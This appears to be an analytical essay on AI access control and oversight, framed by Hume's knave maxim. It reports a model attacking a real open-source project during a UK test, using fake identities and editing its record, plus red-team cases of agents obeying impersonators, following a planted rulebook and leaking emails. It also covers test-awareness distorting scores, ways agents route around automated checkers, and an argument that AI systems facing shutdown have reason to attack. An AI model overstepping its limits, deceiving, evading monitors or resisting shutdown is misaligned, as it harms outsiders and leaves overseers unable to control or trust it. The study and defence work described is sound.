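Attackers can also use someone else's account. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the agency linked the lower cost of such attacks to hacking software combined with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers", who sell access without permission. The agency also said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Its report is therefore evidence that access is being resold, but not that criminals are already using Mythos.

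Screening does little against a thief, because the stolen account belongs to an honest hospital that passed every check. Replacing API keys every seven days limits the damage, but perhaps not by much. If a stolen key worked for the full week, a thief using an unrestricted model as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra could break into about ten networks like Zero Energy one after another, or more by attacking several at once. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived keys for Defense Access and will require logins that resist phishing. The thief would also face that tier's remaining safeguards.

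Better logins are less effective against an approved user who rents out their account. User limits make large-scale sharing harder in the higher tiers, and stored prompts may reveal it, but Defense Access has no default user limit.

### The gatekeeper's own power

Hume's maxim also applies to the company that grants access. Anthropic writes the rules, decides who has broken them and judges the applications. It also decides what happens when a user reports a mistaken block or reapplies.

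Anthropic has commercial reasons to misuse this power. It sells Claude Security, and some of the firms that want Mythos sell their own security products. Fortune reported that shares in several security companies fell 5% to 11% when news of Mythos first broke, because investors feared that AI would reduce demand for their products. Anthropic's offer to put Mythos inside partners' tools suggests that it is not simply trying to shut competitors out. But anyone designing the programme for knaves would want an outsider to review Anthropic's decisions about its competitors.

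Competition gives applicants some protection, since a hospital that Anthropic refuses can try OpenAI. It also gives each company a reason to approve paying customers too easily. So far, both have moved towards restricting access. According to AppSec Santa, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders two weeks after Anthropic's verification programme began. The companies may have been responding to the same danger, but an honest applicant whom both distrust still has few good alternatives.

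A government can overrule the companies, as the US government did in June. But its export controls also interrupted access for honest customers, and when the controls ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations. A hospital in Leeds that relied on Fable 5 had no vote in that decision, much like the colonists Hamilton wrote about, who had no vote in Parliament.

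## The UK test in which a model attacked a real software project

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), although nobody had asked it to. The institute's staff were honest operators with a legitimate purpose, so even a perfect check on users would have approved them.

### What Mythos 5 did

The testers asked each model to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. In one run, Mythos 5 looked for a way in through the real internet. It chose an open-source project that had nothing to do with the exercise. Anyone can read the code of such a project and propose changes to it.

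UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes how Mythos 5 then submitted a change containing malicious code and created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

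UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and counted 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, however, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

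Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). But the model seems to have acted only to finish the exercise, and it did not try to break into UK AISI's own systems. Perhaps an assigned task can excuse bad conduct, much as Hume thought serving a party does.

### The permissions in force

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that UK AISI gave models internet access as standard in its cyber tests at the time. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on public models such as Fable 5.

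| Condition in July | Why the testers chose it | What they might have done if they had presumed a knave |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | The agent needed to download tools, and human attackers use the internet | Refuse it, and copy the tools into the test network beforehand |
| Cyber safeguards off | The test was meant to measure the model's full ability | Allow it, but only without open internet access |
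| No instruction to leave outsiders alone | Alignment training seemed to make one unnecessary | Give the instruction, but not rely on it |
| No live monitoring of the runs | General security monitoring was already in place | Refuse to run the test unwatched |

The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with the first two permissions attacked real targets. That is easier to say in hindsight, but UK AISI admits it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

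Refusing open internet access would probably have had little downside. The test would have been somewhat less realistic, but UK AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. Leaving the safeguards on, however, would have defeated the purpose of the test. Without internet access, even a model with no safeguards could have attacked only a simulated network.

UK AISI could easily have instructed the model to leave outsiders alone, but in effect it relied on the model's character instead. The testers also made a mistake in some prompts that made the exercise appear impossible to the agent within the rules. This probably made it more likely to look elsewhere, but in some runs the agent had the information it needed and still went out of bounds.

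UK AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and it is adding live monitoring. It has also adopted a principle close to Hume's. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says test environments "must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected".

### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident to find out whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added as many as 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real.

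They then let the model continue, while another AI system simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet. They ran each of ten models 25 times with each of nine numbers of clarifications, from zero to 16, for a total of 2,250 runs. The models continued the attack in 42% of runs, counting preparations as well as attempts.

The clarifications made no difference to how often Mythos 5 attacked. With all 16 included, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25. The explicit ban was therefore well worth having, but it was still a parchment barrier, because the model ignored it about one time in eight. Such a ban would normally appear in the model's instructions rather than in a summary, and it might work better there.

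The researchers also stopped at the same point and asked the model directly about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When they gave it the same summary and let it carry on working, it attacked anyway. Five other models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would cause harm. Opus 5.5 never attacked.

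The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what a model said and what it did in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Even so, a lab that screened Mythos 5 with an interview would have got mostly the right answers and learned little about how it would behave on a long task.

When Mythos 5 did say that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often bad. It pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep one. It also argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

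Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when they reasoned badly. They admit that their evidence for this cause is indirect, since they had no details of the training. Unlike Hume's sensible knave, a model that reasons this way may not know it is cheating, and its reasoning can mislead anyone who reads it to monitor the model. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

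### Why newer models' scores are hard to read

The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios similar to the July exercise and tested eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
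| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect score, but it mostly didn't attack because it predicted that the attack would be difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have attacked. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

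The newer Anthropic models look far better than Mythos 5 and gave better reasons. However, they raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the training.

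The scores can't settle this. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 99% of runs, it will attack in only 0.6% of them. Its score could fall from 60% to 0.6% without any change in how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. The earlier calculation, in which five clean results made a knave much less likely, fails for such a model.

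Looking only at runs where the model never mentioned a test would help a little. But a model may suspect a test without writing that down, and runs where it suspects nothing may differ from the rest in other ways.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes everything around it is simulated may attack expecting nobody to get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were made up, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. That is only partly reassuring, since Mythos 5 also called a real maintainer simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic.

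### Withholding a model or limiting its reach

A lab can respond to results like these by refusing to release the model. This protects everyone who would have used it carelessly. It also prevents harms that no limit on the model's access would stop, such as lying to a user in an ordinary conversation. But the decision depends on the tests, which miss a model that detects them and behaves well until they are over, or one that answers questions well but behaves badly on long tasks.

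It also leaves the decision to the company. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had attacked outsiders more often in pre-release tests than two earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI released it anyway. That may have been reasonable, given the model's doubts that the simulation was real and the safeguards on the public version, but a bad result does not automatically lead a company to withhold a model.

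Nor can withholding a model prevent harm during the tests that inform the decision. The July incident happened inside such a test.

Limiting what a model can reach protects people even when the testers have misjudged its character. Without internet access, Mythos 5 could not have contacted the maintainer, whether it was dishonest, confused or just persistent. The limit also works whether or not the model suspects it is being tested.

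However, a limit works only if it is in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by one outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth when it checked transcripts showing internet access that it had overlooked. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

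Limits on a model's permissions also don't prevent harm it can do with the access it still has. A model that writes software for a bank could put a flaw in the code while staying within its permissions. The bank could narrow those permissions further, but the model would eventually be unable to write the software.

A designer can use both methods, because good tests reduce the chance of releasing a knave and limits reduce what a knave can do. In a test, though, strict limits are the better choice, because the testers do not yet know the model's character and no customer loses anything if the model has to work offline.

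### The European Commission's planned investigations

The European Commission is considering whether companies broke the law by failing to contain models during tests. Its inquiries concern the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and Anthropic's incidents, not the UK test. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office sent the two companies formal requests for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The Commission's requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

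On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any. A spokesperson said it had only requested information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales under the EU's AI Act.

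Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Huxiu's legal analysis, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The developers' duties to test models, secure them and report serious incidents may therefore not cover an unreleased model. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter make the opposing argument that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption would presumably be harder to claim for a model already on sale when the company tested it.

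There are good reasons to exempt research. Researchers have to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and a small university group could not afford the compliance work expected of OpenAI. But exempting every unreleased model means trusting companies at a time when they often switch safeguards off and have no customers to notice problems. A narrower exemption could cover research on isolated computers and end when a model can reach the internet, even by mistake.

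Fines might also discourage openness. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. Another company might not look if it expected to be fined for what it found. A legal duty to report serious incidents would make staying silent riskier, but under the narrow reading of the Act, that duty would not apply to unreleased models either.

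## Agents given email accounts and computer access

Many people now give an AI agent lasting access to their email, files and computer, and strangers can often message the agent too. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes what happened when twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make such agents misbehave.

### Two weeks with six agents

The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to chat, email, memory and scheduled tasks. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer without access to the researchers' personal files. It could run any command there and rewrite its own instructions. Every agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions, but other people could email it or talk to it on a chat server.

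The researchers wrote up eleven cases.

| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | To hide a researcher's made-up password, an agent wiped its own email set-up, but the message survived on the provider's server |
| Obeying strangers | Agents ran commands and handed over emails for people who were not their owners |
| Private data | An agent refused to give out a Social Security number, then disclosed the whole email that contained it |
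| Loops | Two agents answered each other for about an hour, and one started background programs with no stopping point |
| Overloading | About ten large attachments put an owner's email server out of action |
| The developer's influence | Kimi's service cut off answers about Hong Kong politics and AI censorship |
| Guilt | A researcher whose name an agent had published pressed it into deleting memories and agreeing to leave the server |
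| Impersonation | A researcher took the owner's display name in a new private chat and got the agent to delete its memory files |
| Teamwork | One agent taught another how to download research papers |
| A planted rulebook | An agent followed rules that a researcher could secretly rewrite |
| Libel | An agent emailed a false accusation to its contacts because someone posing as its owner asked it to |

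In the case about obeying strangers, one researcher asked two agents to list, move and share files without involving their owner. They complied with most of the requests, even those with no clear purpose. One refused to set up a meeting with its owner, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

Another researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email, accused Ash of breaching privacy and said that time was running out. The researcher then asked for a list of every email since the previous day. Ash supplied 124 records, mostly unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine emails. Ash had nothing to gain by complying. The danger came from its willingness to oblige a knavish stranger, which a designer who worried only about a knavish agent would have missed.

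The planted rulebook began as a "constitution" for running the chat server, which a researcher persuaded Ash to help write. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules, including one on which Ash was supposed to trick other agents into shutting down.

Ash refused to follow the holiday rules about half the time. After each refusal, the researcher reworded the rule, sometimes guided by Ash's stated objection, and Ash eventually complied in every case. It sent another agent manipulative emails, removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and shared the link with a third agent unprompted. Hume wanted a constitution that could survive knaves in office, but such a constitution is little use if a knave can amend it unnoticed. The amendment also does more harm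 when officeholders follow the constitution faithfully.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The participants were trying to cause them and did not record every failed attempt. Several people failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded. The owners had also ignored OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people away from the agents' chat channels. The study had no comparison group of agents with narrower permissions, so it cannot show how much any particular limit would have helped.

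The agents resisted some attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations of fake commands meant to switch off its safety rules, and another refused to edit bank details in stored emails. Newer models may resist more. But Shapira and colleagues think one weakness is built into current designs. A language model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's email as the same kind of text, so it has no reliable way to check who is giving an instruction.

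### Least privilege and safe defaults

Computer scientists had to deal with untrustworthy users long before AI agents existed. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sets out design principles for shared computers. Several of these principles are precautionary.

The best-known principle is least privilege, which the hospital in the earlier example followed by giving Mythos only to its security team. Saltzer and Schroeder defended it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so a designer can adopt it without believing that anyone is a knave. This makes it easier to accept than Hume's maxim.

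The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it, rather than allow everything except what a rule forbids. Designers make mistakes either way, but someone usually complains when a system wrongly refuses access, whereas wrongly granted access can go unnoticed for years. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to have a default of this kind. Anthropic explained in 2025 that the agent could read files in its working folder but had to ask before changing anything.

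Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every request against the requester's authority. Ash had no such check outside the model. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user number in an agent's instructions, since a display name is easy to copy. Having ordinary software compare the requester's number with the owner's before a request for private data reached the model would be safer still, because a story about a deadline could not change the result.

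Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes training and instructions, which affect what an agent tends to do, from limits on its surroundings, which determine what it can do. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, can reach only the folders its user selects, and the user decides whether it can only read files, edit them without deleting any, or both edit and delete them. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The machine gets a temporary pass instead, which the user can cancel without changing any passwords.

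### Permissions for a business trip

These principles could apply to an agent that books a sales manager's two-day trip to Chicago and then claims the expenses. The table gives one possible set of limits.

| Power | Free to do | Needs the manager's approval | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The manager's calendar, the travel policy and a folder of receipts | Emails from the airline or hotel | The rest of the mailbox, and payroll |
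| Write | New files in a trip folder | Calendar entries | Changes to receipts or to its own permissions |
| Spend | Nothing | Travel bookings up to $900 in total | Any other purchase |
| Send | Nothing | Calendar invitations and the expense claim | Any other message |

Users can already set some of these limits in both Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who lets Claude read a calendar freely but makes it ask before inviting anyone to a meeting.

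The spending limit should be set on the payment card, so that it holds even if the agent misreads its instructions. The card could work only with travel companies and have a $900 limit.

Some acts should also need a second person's approval, to protect the company from a knavish manager as well as a knavish agent. If the hotel costs more than company policy allows, someone in finance should have to approve the claim as well, because the manager benefits from an expensive hotel. The same goes for raising the card's limit. Saltzer and Schroeder called this separation of privilege and compared it to a lock that needs two keys.

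If someone emails the manager a message with hidden instructions to forward the company's bank details, the agent cannot read it and has no bank details to send. But the agent has to visit the hotel's website, which could also contain hidden instructions. OpenAI limits its programming agent, Codex, to expected websites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Anthropic warns, however, that approving a website means approving everything an agent can do through it. For example, an agent that can enter the manager's name in a booking form can also enter the manager's home address.

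The limits can cause delays. If the airline cancels the flight at midnight, the agent cannot read the airline's email or book another flight until the manager wakes up. The manager could let it read the airline's messages and spend up to $300 on a replacement without asking, which is a small risk compared with giving it access to the whole mailbox.

### What people actually approve

Approvals protect people only if they read what they approve. Anthropic has published several studies of how its customers handle approvals, mostly in Claude Code.

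Users grant more authority as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the typical stretch was still about 45 seconds.

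Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in can fix a badly written paragraph, but it comes too late for an email the agent has already sent. The figures may exaggerate how much individuals change, because people who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it.

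Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Someone who read every prompt closely would also approve 97% of them if 97% were harmless, so this rate does not prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they are not approving everything automatically.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one approval prompt during a programming session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Even so, an approval prompt is a weak safeguard when people refuse dangerous commands so rarely.

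Frequent approval prompts can also lead people to switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks bypassed. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people would apply protection correctly only if it was easy to use. Requiring approval for every action can therefore be perverse in Vermeule's sense, because it drives some users to disable approval entirely.

Many users also lack the knowledge to judge a permission prompt. OpenAI reports that the number of individual Codex users who are not software developers rose 137-fold after August 2025. A sales manager can judge whether to spend $300 on a flight but probably not whether a line of code will delete the wrong files.

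### Automated approval

Both companies now offer approval by an AI system. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. In the experiment, its checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. These included 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the checker allowed.

The checker did a little worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing it on 52 cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, for example by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. The checker missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic advises people who already review every action carefully not to rely on the checker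 for high-stakes systems.

The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. This suits Hume's maxim well, because the agent cannot talk the checker into approving an action. A human approver who reads the agent's explanations could be persuaded by a confident one.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar automatic reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three. In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer caught 90.3% of cases where an agent overstepped its instructions.

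Trębacz and colleagues warn that this does not protect against a model that hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do its damage inside the restricted area, which the reviewer does not check. Each company also uses one of its own models as the reviewer, and a reviewer that shares the agent's flaws adds little protection.

The evidence favors automated checks over approval by tired people, at least for ordinary mistakes. But almost all of it comes from companies that sell these agents and benefit when customers let them work longer. It also concerns programming, where version control can often undo a mistake. The expense claim and the midnight flight still need the limits in the table.

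### Authority that grows with a good record

Instead of fixing an agent's permissions in advance, an owner could widen them as the agent proves itself. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models an organisation that gets recommendations from an AI system and also from an older, tested method. It acts on a weighted average of the two:

action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × tested recommendation

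The weight α is the AI's share of authority, from 0 to 1. If the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund into shares, the tested method recommends 40%, and α is 0.25, then 50% of the fund goes into shares.

The organisation does not know the state of the market, so it gives each possible state a probability, which it updates by Bayes' rule. For instance, it may think there is a 10% chance that the market is in crisis. If the AI produces evidence that favours a crisis by 70 to 30, its estimate rises to about 21%.

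How much authority the AI gets depends partly on what Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

Belief-at-Risk = uncertainty × (1 + instability) × expected loss

Uncertainty is greatest when every state seems equally likely, and instability measures how much the organisation's beliefs have just changed. If a crisis is the only state that causes losses, the new evidence in the example more than triples Belief-at-Risk. The AI's authority then falls, other things being equal, and recovers as the evidence becomes more reliable. The AI cannot gain authority just by reporting more confidence in its own answers.

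Oddly, if an organisation were certain of a crisis, the formula would put Belief-at-Risk at zero however large the expected loss, because there would be no uncertainty. The model's separate penalty for operational risk might still keep the AI's authority low, and Dixon allows that other risk measures could replace Belief-at-Risk.

Dixon tested the policy on simulated investments, with 500 runs for each kind of AI. When the AI became unreliable, a fund that always followed it lost 34.8% of its value at the worst point, compared with 12.5% under the policy. But when the AI was excellent, the fund grew by 8.9% a year if it always followed the AI and only 6.1% under the policy.

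An owner can't apply the weighted average directly to most of an agent's work, because an agent either sends an email or doesn't. But the owner could raise a spending limit or approve more recipients as the agent's record improved.

Hume's sensible knave would do well under such a scheme. The hidden state in Dixon's model is the condition of the market, not the AI's aims. The model estimates the AI's reliability from past results, which cannot expose a knave that is waiting for wider powers. If an owner starts an agent with a $50 spending limit and doubles it after every month without a problem, the limit will be $51,200 after ten such months. An agent that waited could then steal about a thousand times as much as on its first day.

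A good record is better evidence of an agent's competence than of its loyalty. After a hundred correct expense claims, an owner can reasonably stop checking the agent's arithmetic, but should still limit what it can spend. If the limit is $500, a knave that behaves well until it is trusted can take no more than that at once.

### Can an agent have a reason to behave?

A ceiling might even make a knave behave, if stealing $500 today would mean losing authority that it values more. That would harness the knave's self-interest, but it works only with an agent that cares about its future authority.

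In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt argues that the incentives, monitoring and enforcement people use to control human agents may fail with AI agents, which make decisions nobody can interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. One example is an agent told to make $1 million online within a few months from a $100,000 investment. A commission and the threat of prison might keep a human trader honest, but they may not influence an AI agent.

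The experiment with dangerous commands supports part of Kolt's argument, since human monitors did badly and got worse as prompts accumulated. The automated checker did much better, which suggests that monitoring can keep up with an agent's speed if people trust another AI system to do it. Kolt also proposes new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and establish who is liable for them. This would rely on the interests of the people and companies behind an agent rather than on what the agent wants.

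*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues that future AI systems with goals of their own should have something to lose. The law treats such systems as property, so people can switch them off or retrain them at will. A system that expects this has a reason to attack first, and people who fear an attack have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein would let these systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Both sides could then profit from trade for years, and either would lose those profits by starting a conflict.

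The argument that trade gives an AI system a reason to keep the peace depends on how long the system expects to last. Suppose an attack would gain it 50 once and end all trade, while peace would gain it 10 a year. If it has a 90% chance of surviving from each year to the next, it can expect 100 in total from peace, which is more than it would gain by attacking. If the chance is only 50%, it can expect only 20 from peace, and attacking is the better choice. To give their models a reason to keep the peace, labs that often replace them would have to promise them a longer future, unless each model cared about its successors.

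Giving AI systems rights would also weaken precaution, because a system with money and enforceable contracts could rent computers and hire people. The risk might be worth taking with a system that was already powerful enough to be dangerous and wanted things people could sell it. Ash and the other agents in the February study do not fit that description, since they seldom used their tools to act unprompted and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions.

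*Institutional AI*, a framework from 2026, proposes sanctions that do not require an agent to have rights. A public rulebook outside the model lists what agents may do, the penalty for each breach and how an offender can return to good standing. Software monitors the agents and applies the penalties. In a related experiment, AI agents ran simulated companies that could increase their profits by colluding to limit production. Penalties greatly reduced serious collusion, while a ban that was only written into the agents' instructions made no reliable difference.

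This result is evidence that incentives can work on at least some AI agents. But the experiment gave the agents the goal of making a profit, which a fine could reduce. An agent with a different goal might treat the same fine as an acceptable price, as the Haifa parents may have treated theirs.

Coding agents are also trained to finish their tasks, and automated checks make use of that drive. Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval if the checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so an agent will usually finish sooner if it finds a permitted route. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. But the same drive may have led Mythos 5 to attack a stranger's project in July, and it could lead a coding agent to try to fool its checker. OpenAI watches for attempts to fool the checker and stops an agent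 after repeated refusals.

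## OpenAI's board and its power over the company

In September 2017, the founders of OpenAI were arguing over who would control it. OpenAI was then a small nonprofit that needed billions of dollars' worth of computing power, so the founders planned a company that could take money from investors. Elon Musk wanted to own more than half of the new company and be its chief executive. On 20 September, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk in an email that it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator".

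They were applying the knave principle to a founder. Musk had told them he did not want to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. They thought he might keep control anyway once the company came close to building it, though they did not accuse him of lying. Since another structure could avoid the danger, they saw no reason to rely on his intentions. In the same email, which OpenAI (2024) later published, they asked why Sam Altman, another founder, cared so much about being chief executive. They also admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they were thinking about their own shares.

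A week earlier, Musk had proposed a board on which he would appoint four of the first seven directors. He expected new investors to bring in more directors, until he had about a quarter of the votes on a board of 16. But each new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so a knave in his position could have used his four appointees to block newcomers and keep his majority for good.

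Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over, and he resigned as co-chair the following February. OpenAI published these emails while Musk was suing it, so it may have left out messages that supported him.

### What the 2019 structure presumed

In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company controlled by its nonprofit. The nonprofit's board had a duty to the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, and no duty to make money for investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. According to a 2022 text message that OpenAI published, the board could also cancel all the shares if safety required it.

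OpenAI treated its investors much as Hume would have advised. It used their desire for profit to raise money, but capped their returns and gave them no vote on who joined the board. The cap was a weak restraint, because an investor whose stake had grown tenfold still had reason to want it to grow further.

The founders guarded against a bad chief executive by letting the board dismiss one without asking investors. Altman became chief executive and took no shares in the company. That removed one motive for putting profit ahead of the mission, but not the ambition that had puzzled Brockman and Sutskever. He also had a seat on the board that supervised him.

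Staff were trusted the most. Many held shares, and the structure had no provision for a mass departure. In 2017 Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they expected the company to become much more important than any individual. But in 2023 almost the whole staff threatened to leave.

### Five days in November 2023

By then the board had six members. Altman and Brockman ran the company, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

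On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They announced he had been "not consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Caputo (2024) notes in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that they saw this as a threat to OpenAI's mission. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned that evening. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had almost no warning.

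On Saturday, investors and senior staff pressed the board to reinstate Altman. A senior executive told employees that the board had fired him over a breakdown in communication, not over misconduct or safety concerns.

On Sunday, Altman returned to the office for talks, which failed. That night the board replaced Murati, who supported his return, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

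By Monday morning, Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Sutskever signed the letter too, so only three of the four directors who had removed Altman still supported the decision.

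Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Mollman (2023) described in *Elon Musk says Ilya Sutskever should jump ship for xAI or Tesla* how awkward this was for Sutskever, who had helped remove a chief executive whom employees and investors supported so strongly.

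The old board did win two concessions: Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and Altman accepted an investigation. In March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal. Altman then rejoined the board.

### Why the dismissal did not last

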